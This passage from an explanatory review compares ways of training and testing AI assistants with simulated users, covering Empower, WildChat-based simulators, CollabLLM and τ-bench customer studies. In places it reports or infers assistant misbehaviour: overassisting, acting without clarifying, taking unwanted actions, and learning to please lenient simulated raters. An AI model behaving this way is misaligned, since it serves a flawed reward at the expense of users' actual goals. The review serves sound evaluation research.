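Participants accepted Empower's suggestions at a higher rate, but multiplying the averages gives about 17 accepted suggestions per participant with Empower and 21 with the untrained assistant. Empower displayed about a third as much text, so participants had less to read and reject. With Empower, they also deleted fewer characters from the suggestions they accepted, but this may only be because those suggestions were shorter.

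Participants gave much weaker evidence that the assistant understood what they were trying to write. Only 11 of the 18 found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance ($p = 0.24$). The study mainly shows that people like an assistant that interrupts less and writes less at a time. Such an assistant would be useful in other settings too, since *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) found that language models helping with problems intervene earlier and more often than human helpers do. The paper mentions training for empowerment as a possible remedy.

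The tasks also required the assistants to infer little about what participants intended. By the time participants tried the assistants, they had spent up to 25 minutes on the same problem, so they probably had a plan. Descriptive function names in the starter code, such as one for reading a grid, also revealed part of the task to the assistant. Because the unassisted attempt always came first, the study can't show whether either assistant was better than none.

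Gemma, acting as the programmer, accepted 67% of suggestions from the Llama-3.1-8B version of Empower, while people accepted 8%. The different values of $\eta$ may account for some of this gap, but the untrained assistants show a similar one. Gemma accepted 38% of their suggestions with no length limit and 65% with a limit of 10 tokens, while people accepted 6% with a limit of 20. The simulation correctly predicted that Empower would do better than an untrained assistant, but it greatly overestimated how often people would accept suggestions.

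### What the result says about Gemma's programs

An assistant fine-tuned only on a model's programs can be better for people than the same assistant without fine-tuning, even though the training data here included Gemma's failed attempts and patterns particular to its programs. Stopping early may have limited the harm from these flaws. In the dinner recipe example, an assistant that asked before answering depended less on the accuracy of its simulated users. Stopping to let the user continue gives similar protection, although a limit of $\eta = 4$ weakens it.

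The experiments don't show whether human programs would have worked better, because every fine-tuned assistant in the 2025 version of the paper learned from a model's programs. Ellis and colleagues published another version in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference. According to its abstract, the method "only requires offline examples of human-written text". The abstract reports the same preference among 18 people and no longer includes the 192% gain in simulation.

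The human study also doesn't separate the effects of the training data and of stopping early. Without any training programs, an untrained model could apply the same limit to its own predictions while the user types, and stop when the next token becomes too uncertain. If people liked that assistant just as much, it would hardly matter who had written the programs. A 20-token limit is a weak substitute for this comparison because it cuts off suggestions at arbitrary points.

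### Whether models write more predictable code

If a model's programs are more predictable to the scorer than human programs, Empower will select longer passages from them. The assistant will then learn to keep writing at points where a person's next step would be uncertain. Recent measurements suggest that human and model code differ in predictability, but the size of the difference depends greatly on how researchers measure it.

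Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, collected 787,562 human functions in Python, Java and C from open-source projects. They had three models write each function again from its description. They then took simple statistical models that predict a token from the few tokens before it, trained them on each author's code, and measured their average surprise on other code by the same author.

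In the raw Python results, human code averaged 5.06 bits per token, compared with 4.31 for DeepSeek-Coder and 5.26 for ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's code was less predictable than people's. Much of this came from the names ChatGPT gave variables and functions. When the researchers replaced names and values with generic labels, human code became the least predictable in all three languages. In Python it averaged about 0.95 bits, compared with 0.82 for ChatGPT and 0.75 for DeepSeek-Coder.

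Their test across authors is closer to Empower's setup, in which one model scores another model's code. A statistical model trained on ChatGPT's Python code had a perplexity of 31 on DeepSeek-Coder's code and about 88 on human code. Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would produce the same average surprise, so human code averaged about 1.5 more bits of surprise per token. With $\eta = 0.32$, a difference of that size would change nearly every stopping point.

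The difference is probably much smaller for a scorer like Llama, because large language models learn from enormous amounts of human code, while the statistical models Improta and colleagues used were trained on code by only one author. Functions from open-source projects also differ from contest programs. The human Python functions were about twice as long as the versions written by language models. Improta and colleagues attribute this partly to the models leaving out error handling and unusual cases, and contest programs seldom need much code for either.

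Ashkenazi, Brenner and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning*, tried to tell human and model programs apart using the probabilities that CodeLlama-7B, a coding model from Meta, assigned to the programs' tokens. One of their two main datasets, APPS, contains Python problems with solutions by many different people. They reported the chance that a measure would correctly rank a random human program and a random model program, where 50% is guessing.

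When CodeLlama was given only the code, its average entropy put human and model programs in the right order 52% of the time, and the probability it gave to the tokens in each program did so 66% of the time. Its predictions were therefore about equally uncertain for both kinds of program, but people tended to choose tokens it had given a lower probability. The second term in the formula for average surprise would produce this difference. Empower uses the same kind of measure, so it would probably treat human and model programs somewhat differently.

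The size of the difference depended on which model wrote the program. The same measure gave the right order 54% of the time for programs by GPT-4o mini, 73% for CodeGemma-7B and 74% for Claude 3 Haiku. Of these, CodeGemma is the closest to the Gemma model that wrote the training programs, though it is older and smaller.

It also mattered that CodeLlama wasn't given the problem. When Ashkenazi and colleagues included the original problem statement, entropy alone produced the right order 92% of the time. Hiding the problem from the scorer may have made Ellis and colleagues' method less sensitive to who wrote the training programs, at least near the beginning of a program, where the code reveals little about its purpose.

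Where a suggestion stops depends on how surprise is spread across the tokens, as well as on the average. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) cites earlier research in which code from language models had more uniform perplexity than human code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's passage and a person's passage each contain ten tokens and two bits of surprise in total. The model's tokens carry 0.2 bits each, while the person's first nine carry 0.02 bits each and the tenth carries 1.82. With $\eta = 0.32$, Empower keeps one token of the model's passage and nine of the person's. Human programs could therefore even produce longer suggestions that end at clearer decisions.

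Classifiers can detect these and other differences very reliably. In *CoDet-M4*, Orel, Azizov and Nakov (2025) trained classifiers to recognize code written by models. The best one was right about 97.7% of the time on solutions to Codeforces problems, while always guessing "human" would have been right about 78% of the time. That shows a substantial distribution gap in the kind of program that Ellis and colleagues used. However, the human solutions had all passed the site's tests and the models' solutions didn't have to, so bugs may have helped the classifier.

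### The comparison that is missing

Ellis and colleagues took their problems from MatrixStudio's *Codeforces-Python-Submissions*, a public dataset with at least 100,000 entries that included human programs. They removed duplicate problems and had the model that would play the programmer write new solutions. The training programs therefore suited the simulated programmer, but not the 18 people who later used the assistant.

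Some of the human submissions look unlike typical model code. One capitalizes a word by turning it into a list of letters, storing the first letter in a variable, converting it to upper case, putting it back and joining the list. Most of its variables have one-letter names. A chat model would more likely capitalize the word in one line, so an assistant trained only on the chat model's programs might have trouble predicting this person's next step.

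Without training a model or recruiting participants, researchers could first take one human submission and one Gemma program for each of the 4,138 problems, run the same scorer over both, and record where the passages end. This would show whether the passages in human programs are shorter or longer than those in Gemma's, and whether they end at different kinds of choices, such as names or data structures. If the passages ended in nearly the same places, the remaining risk would be that the assistant picks up Gemma's style and mistakes.

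The next step would be to train two assistants that differ only in who wrote their programs, and let people use both. Several things could distort the comparison:

- The same value of $\eta$ may produce suggestions of different lengths, and people may simply prefer shorter ones. Researchers would need to compare the assistants at equal average length as well as at equal $\eta$.
- Gemma's programs include failed attempts. The human submissions should contain a similar share of failures, or the comparison would also measure the effect of correct code.
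- The scorer may have seen old Codeforces submissions during its original training. They would then seem more predictable than new human code.

The study would also need many more people. With 18 participants and a one-sided test, at least 13 have to prefer the same assistant for the result to be significant. Two versions of Empower would probably differ less from each other than Empower differs from an untrained model. If 60% of people preferred the version trained on human programs, researchers would need about 150 participants for an 80% chance of detecting that preference.

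Even human submissions are an imperfect record of how people program. Gemma writes from beginning to end, so the first half of its program existed before the rest was written. A person may write the main function first, add a helper above it, and delete an early attempt before submitting, so the first half of the finished submission may never have been on their screen by itself. To learn what people do next in a half-written program, an assistant would need recordings of them editing it.

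## A chat assistant trained against different simulated users

A chat log keeps every message a person sent, in order, while a submitted program shows only the finished work. WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI's chat models, is large enough to train a simulated user on. Suh and colleagues used it to compare the effects of training an assistant with different simulated users, a comparison that is missing for the coding assistant. They trained copies of one assistant with four simulated users, kept everything else the same, and had people try two of the resulting assistants.

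### Four simulated users

All four simulators start from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model from Alibaba, and receive a short description of the hidden goal. They differ in how much of their behavior comes from real users.

| Simulator | First message | Later messages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | Chat model playing a user | Chat model playing a user |
| Role-play, real opening | Real WildChat user | Chat model playing a user |
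| Role-play, personas | Real WildChat user | Chat model playing a randomly chosen kind of user |
| Fine-tuned | Real WildChat user | Model trained on WildChat users' messages |

The model's standard role-playing instructions are to save effort, make vague requests at first, mention preferences and occasionally make mistakes. The persona version sometimes replaces these with instructions to be impatient, misspell about one word in five, or ask things the assistant can't know. Plain role-play is the most common choice in published work because it needs no human data.

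For the fine-tuned simulator, the researchers used the method from *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025). They trained the model by behavior cloning on the users' side of 268,636 conversations, including where each person left. Like the Overcooked clones, it sometimes got stuck. When it repeated its previous message, the program made it try again with more randomness.

### The training loop

The assistant was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model far smaller than commercial assistants. In each practice conversation, it took turns with the simulator until the simulator ended the conversation or had sent five messages. Two judge models, Qwen3-32B and a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, then read the conversation and the hidden goal. Each scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10, and the average was the reward.

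The learning algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares conversations that begin the same way. The program ran five from each starting point. If they scored 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, for example, it made the assistant's replies in the first two more probable and those in the last two less probable. All five had to use the same persona, because otherwise the assistant would have been rewarded for being paired with an easy user. Each assistant was trained in roughly 100,000 conversations.

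### What people preferred

Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. They chose a topic from a list and answered a few questions about what they had in mind. At every turn, two anonymous assistants replied side by side. The participant picked the better reply, explained the choice, and continued from that reply for at least five turns.

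The study included the untrained assistant, the one trained with the plain role-player, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. At least 90 people compared each pair. A tie counts as half a win in the win rates.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play training against no training | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Fine-tuned-simulator training against no training | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
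| Fine-tuned-simulator training against plain role-play training | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-player produced no improvement that people reliably noticed, though the interval includes a small one. Training with the fine-tuned simulator helped, but the untrained assistant still won about 42% of the time.

In their explanations, participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as natural and personal, but some found its writing too long or too literary. They liked the complete, tidy drafts from the assistant trained with role-play, but often found them stiff and full of bullet points.

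Both assistants continued from the reply the participant had picked, so the study measured the quality of single replies better than the ability to steer a conversation. If one assistant asked a good question and the participant picked that reply, both assistants saw the answer, and the one that hadn't asked benefited just as much on the next turn.

### Results on a benchmark from the same website

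People tried only two of the four trained assistants. Suh and colleagues compared all four on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult tasks from WildChat conversations that they had kept out of training. The assistant reads a real conversation and writes only the last reply. Three judge models not used in training then vote on whether the reply meets each requirement on a checklist averaging 11.4 items. An assistant wins a task if it meets more of the requirements than the other assistant.

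| Simulator used in training | Requirements met | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Plain role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play, real opening | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play, personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 68.4% |

The order was the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with an assistant half the size.

These results help interpret the human study, where one simulator was fine-tuned and began with real requests, while the other was a plain role-player that invented its own. On WildBench, the assistants trained with these two simulators scored 7.9 points apart, and real openings account for 3.0 of those points. The other 4.9 points are the gap between the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator and one trained with a role-player that also began with real requests. The assistant trained with personas came closest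 to the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, but people never compared those two.

The advantage over plain role-play also depends on the task. It was 12.9 points in creative writing, 11.8 in role-playing games and 10.2 in editing, with no significant difference in math or in coding and debugging. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in math and coding depends mostly on whether the assistant can solve the problem, which practice with a more realistic user doesn't teach. The human study covered only writing, so it probably tested the fine-tuned simulator on one of the tasks where it helps most.

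WildBench may also favor the fine-tuned simulator because both are based on conversations from the same website. The human study doesn't have this problem, because its participants came from elsewhere.

### How a matched test hides the failure

The researchers also tested every assistant with every simulator, and with a second fine-tuned simulator used only for testing. They trained this one on later WildChat conversations, where people mostly talked to newer models. The scores below are out of 100. Each row is a test user, and each column is the simulator the assistant trained with.

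| Test user | None | Plain role-play | Real opening | Personas | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play, real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play, personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

A developer who trained an assistant with the plain role-player and then tested it with the same role-player would see its score rise from 68.5 to 88.5, even though people liked this assistant no better than the untrained one. The developer would also see no reason to switch simulators, because the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scores only 0.2 points higher on this test. When the fine-tuned simulator is the test user, the two assistants differ by 9.6 points.

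The plain role-player is so cooperative that every trained assistant does well with it, much as every flight-booking policy did well with the bigram caller. Testing each assistant with every simulator exposes this weakness without the expense of recruiting people, and here it correctly predicted which assistant people would prefer.

The test with the fine-tuned simulator still gave the role-play-trained assistant too much credit. That assistant scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, an improvement that people didn't notice. The judges may be part of the reason, because the same two models supplied both the training rewards and the test scores. On WildBench, which used different judges, the same training added only 2.5 points. A crossed test is therefore more informative when the judge changes as well as the user.

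Suh and colleagues also compared how the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator and the one trained on role-play with real openings scored as conversations got longer. With the role-player as the test user, the difference between the two assistants stayed about the same. It grew when the fine-tuned simulator was the test user, because both assistants scored lower in longer conversations and the role-play-trained one fell faster. The researchers compare this to the compounding errors of a clone.

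Some of the decline may occur because the fine-tuned simulator can leave early, so the conversations that reach a fifth message may be those in which the user still hasn't got what they wanted. In the human study, where everyone stayed for at least five turns, the win rate of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator tended to rise over those turns, but the estimates for single turns are imprecise.

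### Larger simulators

To test whether a better chat model would simulate users better, Suh and colleagues replaced the model behind the persona simulator with newer ones, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The resulting assistants met 57.5% and 59.2% of WildBench's requirements, compared with 57.7% for the original, and neither difference was significant.

Larger fine-tuned simulators did produce better assistants. Assistants trained with simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements, respectively. Most of the gain came from the step to 32 billion, and the assistant trained with that simulator beat the one trained with the 14-billion simulator on 56.8% of tasks.

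The researchers' explanation is that a larger model writes more fluently but won't necessarily write more like an ordinary user unless it trains on users' messages. Larger fine-tuned simulators did predict real messages better, with perplexity falling from 4.85 to 4.22 to 4.01 as model size increased. Suh and colleagues also cite *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* as evidence that stronger chat models don't necessarily imitate users more faithfully. Their experiment stops at 32 billion parameters, so it can't show what a much more capable role-player would do.

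Some kinds of realism also seem to matter more than others. The assistants' ranking broadly matched the ranking of the simulators they were trained with on judging when to end a conversation, but not on copying people's capitalization.

### Goals that a model wrote down

WildChat doesn't record what its users wanted, so Suh and colleagues had Qwen3-32B read each complete conversation and summarize the user's goal. The simulator then pursued that goal, and the judges scored the assistant against it. The assistant therefore learned to serve one model's interpretation of what each user wanted.

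A summary of a person's goal can omit part of what they wanted. In one example, Qwen3-32B extracted the goal of converting a website into a PDF. In the conversation, the assistant listed some steps, the person asked it to do the conversion for them, it said it couldn't, and the person left. The summary omits the person's wish to have the work done for them, so a judge who relied on it could give a high score to a clear list of steps.

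Nothing in the training loop would reveal such a mistake. The simulator and the judges use the same summary, and Qwen3-32B is also one of the two training judges, so its misreadings can affect both the goal and the score. Using a single summary also fixes the goal from the first message, as with Pietquin's simulated caller.

These problems limit what the 58.1% means. It shows that an assistant trained to serve machine-written goals was somewhat better at serving people's own goals in writing, but nobody measured how often the machine-written goals were right. The problems don't make the comparison between simulators unfair, because all four received goals from the same source. They also don't affect the final test, in which participants judged replies by what they themselves wanted.

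### Training on the transcripts directly

With this many real conversations, developers could also train the assistant without the simulator. Suh and colleagues tried this by giving the assistant the first part of a real conversation, having it write one reply, and using the same judges to reward that reply.

On WildBench, this assistant met 61.0% of the requirements and tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3% of the time. It beat all three assistants trained with role-players. WildBench favors this method because both use single replies to real conversations. In simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher with each of the five test users.

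Most of the benefit may therefore come from real users' messages, whether the assistant learns from them directly or through a simulator. A simulator should help more when a reply is useful only later in the conversation, as a clarifying question is. People didn't try the assistant trained directly on transcripts, so it's unclear whether they would notice the difference.

### CollabLLM, which worked with a role-player

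In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant with simulated users and reported clear gains with real people. They started from the problem that chat models usually learn from ratings of single replies, where a question rates lower than a complete answer even if the question leads to a better result two turns later.

They therefore scored each reply by what happened after it. If $h$ is the conversation so far, $m$ is the reply, $g$ is the hidden goal and $f$ is a possible continuation, the reward for the reply is

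$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\bigl[R(h, m, f \mid g)\bigr].$$

To estimate this average, the training program simulated three continuations of up to two turns each, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. The score for a whole conversation has three parts:

$$R = \text{task score} - \min(\lambda N, 1) + \text{interactivity}.$$

The task score measures the result, such as whether a math answer is correct or how closely a document matches a reference text. $N$ is the number of tokens in the conversation. For documents, $\lambda = 0.0001$, so a 2,000-token conversation loses 0.2 points. A judge model scores interactivity, which includes asking relevant questions.

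In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives a full function that also removes common words, which the user didn't want. Another reply asks which splitting method to use. A judge of immediate helpfulness rated the full function higher, while the new reward was much higher for the question.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and tested it on editing documents, writing code and solving math problems. They compared it with the untrained model, both with and without instructions to ask questions. On average, the trained model's task scores were 18.5% higher than the better baseline's, and its interactivity was 46.3% higher. In math, the share of correct answers rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user in both training and testing, and training had rewarded interactivity directly.

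For the human study, 201 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk each wrote a document with one of the three assistants. They exchanged at least eight messages with it and rated the document and the conversation from 1 to 10. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained assistant than with the untrained one, and people finished 10.4% faster. About 57% of people using the trained assistant rated their document "very good", compared with 39% of those using the untrained one. One participant liked being made to "think of things you never thought of", but another complained about having to repeat information.

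### Whether the two studies conflict

Suh and colleagues based their role-playing instructions on Wu and colleagues' prompts and followed the same study protocol, so something else must explain the different results. The studies differ in several other ways.

| | Wu and colleagues | Suh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Role-playing user | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-14B |
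| What the simulator knows | The full problem or target document | A short summary of a goal |
| Reward | Task result, brevity and interactivity | Helpfulness |
| Training on another assistant's replies | Yes, GPT-4o's | No |
| Human test | Each person rates one assistant | Each person compares two replies per turn |
| Role-play training compared with none | 17.6% higher satisfaction | 50.6% win rate |

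The reward probably matters. Wu and colleagues rewarded their assistant for asking questions and for keeping the conversation short, and participants noticed the questions. Suh and colleagues rewarded general helpfulness, and a long, tidy draft can score well on that when the simulated user is easy to please.

The training on GPT-4o's replies is a second possible reason. Before practicing with the simulator, Wu and colleagues' assistant learned from conversations in which GPT-4o had played the assistant, so some of the improvement may come from imitating a much stronger model rather than from practice with the simulated user.

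The human tests also reward different behavior. In Wu and colleagues' study, an assistant that asked a good question benefited for the rest of the conversation. But participants had instructions to share their notes gradually instead of pasting them all in at once, and the simulator had similar instructions to be vague at first. Holding back information made participants behave more like the simulator and made the assistant's questions more useful, so the gain might be smaller with users who explain everything in their first message.

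The two studies are compatible. CollabLLM shows that training with a role-player can produce an assistant that people prefer to an untrained one, but it didn't test a simulator trained on real users. Suh and colleagues show that such a simulator worked better than a role-player under their reward. Neither team tried one with CollabLLM's reward, so it is unknown whether it would still help there.

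### Asking about a picture

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues also found, in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (October 2026), that practice with a role-player carried over to people. They trained Qwen3-8B to ask questions before writing a prompt for an image generator. The goals came from people's detailed descriptions of photographs. A model split each description into separate details, hid between 1 and 15 of them, and turned the rest into a short request.

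The simulated user, played by Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, could see the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The reward was the share of hidden details that reached the final prompt $y$:

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\chi_i(y),$$

where $k$ is the number of hidden details and $\chi_i(y)$ is 1 if a judge model finds detail $i$ in the prompt, and 0 otherwise.

When the assistant could ask simulated users one question per hidden detail, training raised the share of details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it couldn't ask anything, the trained version recovered 13.6% and the untrained version 14.8%, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses.

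Seventy-six people then tried to reproduce photographs with both versions, writing their own requests and answering as many questions as they liked. The trained version brought the final prompt and image closer to the target, raising the image's similarity score by 0.016, compared with 0.0085 for the untrained version. With the trained version, participants answered fewer questions (2.8 per picture instead of 4.9) and finished about 18% faster, although the questions were longer. A model computed the similarity scores, so the study doesn't show how satisfied people were with the images.

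The simulated users did not stop answering the way real people did. Some never stopped, and others stopped after a random number of questions, regardless of how good the questions were. Real participants stopped sooner with the better assistant, perhaps because they felt they had already said enough.

This error did little harm, probably because the rest of the simulator's task was easy. If an assistant asks what color the car is, a person looking at the photograph and a model reading its description will usually give the same answer. A reaction to a draft of a personal statement is much harder to predict from the goal alone. This difference may be why a role-player was good enough here but not in Suh and colleagues' study.

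### Direct comparisons since

Two other studies from 2026 compared role-playing and fine-tuned simulators as training partners, with different results. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built simulated chess students from individual players' recorded games. These simulators predicted a player's move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 role-playing the same player. They then trained a chess tutor on rewards from each kind of simulator. Expert raters judged the tutor trained with the fine-tuned simulator more accurate, better at guiding and more personalized than the one trained with GPT-5.4.

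GPT-5.4 is far more capable than the role-players that Suh and colleagues used, so this result is some evidence that a stronger chat model doesn't remove the need for human data. But the raters were chess experts judging the tutor's advice, so it's not clear that players would learn more from that advice.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller difference between the two kinds of simulator. Its 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant was evaluated on WildBench using Suh and colleagues' procedure. The assistant met 28.8% of the requirements before training, 39.8% after practice with a role-player and 40.6% after practice with a fine-tuned simulator. Both simulators began with real opening messages. In Suh and colleagues' closest comparison, which used an assistant of the same size, the difference was 5.1 points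 rather than 0.8.

Naous and colleagues used smaller simulators, with 4 billion parameters, and rewarded the assistant after every turn instead of once per conversation. Either change could have helped the role-player or weakened the fine-tuned simulator. They also trained a simulator to rate each reply privately before answering it. Using those ratings as the reward raised the result to 41.4% and cut the computation by more than half, because training no longer needed a separate judge.

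They didn't test any of these assistants with people. In Suh and colleagues' study, a 7.9-point difference on WildBench corresponded to a 57.3% win rate among people, so a 0.8-point difference would probably be too small for users to notice.

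## Simulated customers compared with human participants

Most of the chat studies judged a simulator by the assistant it helped train. A more direct check is to replace the simulator with people, keep the assistant and tasks the same, and compare the conversations. Two teams did this in 2026 with the customer-service benchmark τ-bench.

### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an assistant that works for an online shop or an airline. The assistant has tools for looking up and changing orders or bookings, and a written policy on what it may do. The simulated customer follows an instruction that the assistant can't see, so the assistant has to learn what the customer wants from the conversation. In one retail task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no clicky keyboard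 comes in full size with a colored backlight, the customer would rather exchange only the thermostat.

Afterward, a program compares the shop's database with the one correct final state. It also searches the assistant's messages for any facts the customer was supposed to receive. The assistant scores 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise, so it needs to both find out the hidden goal and use the tools properly. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

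### Four differences in behavior

The larger human study is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, by Zhou, Sun and colleagues. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer. Three people tried each of the 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the assistant throughout.

The two studies with human participants compared their messages with the simulated customers' messages on four dimensions, mostly by counting words and phrases from fixed lists. Neither study trained an assistant, so any claim about what an assistant would learn from these differences is an inference.

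The first dimension is communication style. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% contained a polite phrase such as "please" or "thanks", compared with 15.3%. When the assistant asked for a name and ZIP code in one task, the participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o answered in full sentences. An assistant trained with GPT-4o as the customer would get little practice with fragments, so it might learn to expect customers to spell out what they mean and misread a person's one-word answer. It might also learn that "thank you" is not evidence of whether the customer got what they wanted, because GPT-4o is polite so often.

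The second difference is how much information each message contains. UserLM-8B, a model fine-tuned to simulate users, included an average of 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers and email addresses, in each message, compared with 2.6 for people. In the task with the ZIP code, the air purifier return, GPT-4o finished in three messages, while the human participant needed eight and gave details only when asked. As in the dinner recipe example, an assistant trained on such forthcoming customers would learn to assume that unmentioned constraints don't exist. It might then send the keyboard customer a compact model without asking whether size matters.

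As a simulated customer, GPT-4o sounded unsure in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate of 7.3%, even when its instruction left nothing open. An assistant trained with it could learn to ignore "maybe" and go ahead without clarifying. UserLM-8B sounded unsure in only 3.0% of its messages, and it used phrases like "definitely" in 10.6%, compared with 1.0% for people. Training with this simulator could teach an assistant that customers always know exactly what they want.

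The last dimension is how customers react when something goes wrong. People used more accusatory language, while some simulators were quicker to suggest an alternative. GPT-4o did so in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. These figures count phrases in all messages, so they don't show how often GPT-4o gave way after a mistake. In one airline task, the assistant pulled up a booking that didn't match the customer's trip. The human participant answered "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o apologized and asked the assistant to add three bags to the mismatched booking anyway. An assistant trained on responses like GPT-4o's would learn that customers are happy to swap their goal for a nearby one, and that an action was right if nobody objected to it.

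The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. It did worse with the four models fine-tuned to simulate people, but Zhou and colleagues think this was because those models couldn't follow a complicated instruction.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), a later study, partly tests these inferences. It describes an assistant trained partly on simulated customers that the researchers had tuned to resemble the participants in these 495 conversations. This assistant completed 36.4% of tasks with people, compared with 29.5% for one trained only on the default simulated customers, and took fewer unwanted actions. The comparison covered 239 chats in all, so the difference in completion rate could be due to chance.

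### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combined their measurements into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index. For each behavior, they compare the simulator's rate $M$ with the human rate $H$:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100.$$

Equal rates give 100. GPT-4o's 1.0% of short messages against people's 29.0% gives about 7, and its politeness gives about 48. Averaging the behaviors in each dimension produces four scores, $D_1$ to $D_4$. The index adds two more parts:

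$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\bigl(D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+100(1-\text{ECE})+\text{Eval}\bigr).$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between the assistant's success with the simulator and its success with people on tasks of similar difficulty. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the assistant match people's. To see how high a score is realistic, the researchers also compared the three groups of participants with one another.

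| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Ratings | ECE | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.4 | 73.5 | 56.0 | 43.6 | 68.8 | 0.086 | 61.9 |

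DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the 31 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash has one of the lower scores, yet its calibration error is almost as small as the error between groups of people. It behaves quite unlike a human customer but makes the tasks about as hard for the assistant as a human customer would. That may be good enough for testing an assistant, but less so for training one.

The index compares average rates across all the tasks, so a simulator whose customers all behave alike can score well if their common rate is near the human average. Matching overall rates also doesn't show that a customer's words indicate the right intent.

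Newer models were not reliably better at playing customers. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the much older Claude 3 Haiku at 61.8, and only the GPT models tended to improve with general ability. In a small test of 50 tasks, telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt, push back and show frustration didn't help either. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks, but the share expressing doubt rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people.

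Training on human conversations from the same kind of setting looks more promising. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) reports that models with at most a billion parameters performed well when fine-tuned to simulate a company's real customers, while conversations from a prompted GPT-4o-mini scored very low on realism. *MIMESIS* (2026) introduces a trained nine-billion-parameter simulator whose calibration error on τ-bench was 0.069, compared with 0.188 for GPT-5.5.

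### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

Some developers also use the simulated customer to rate how well the assistant did. After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues' participants filled in a survey, and GPT-5.1 answered the same questions about the same conversations. GPT-5.1's answers averaged 1.11 points higher than people's on a three-point question about whether the assistant seemed human-like. They were also 0.83 points higher on a five-point question about willingness to use the assistant again, but slightly lower on whether the task had succeeded.

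GPT-5.1 was rating conversations that people had held, so easier conversations can't explain why its ratings were so high. An assistant rewarded with such ratings would probably learn that customers are content with answers they actually find robotic.

The automatic check doesn't track people's opinions either. Participants judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check. In 33% of those that passed, they said the assistant had failed or only partly succeeded. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were nearly the same whether the conversation had passed or failed.

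The disagreement could mean that the check was wrong or that the participants were. A conversation fails the check if the customer accepts a different keyboard from the one in the script, even if the customer is happy with it. But a customer can be satisfied because the assistant said it had made an exchange that it had botched. The study doesn't separate these two kinds of disagreement. Earlier audits had found faulty tasks and rewards in this version of τ-bench. Callers on the Cambridge telephone line were about as generous as these participants toward calls that fell short.

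### Hard tasks, moderate tasks and the calibration error

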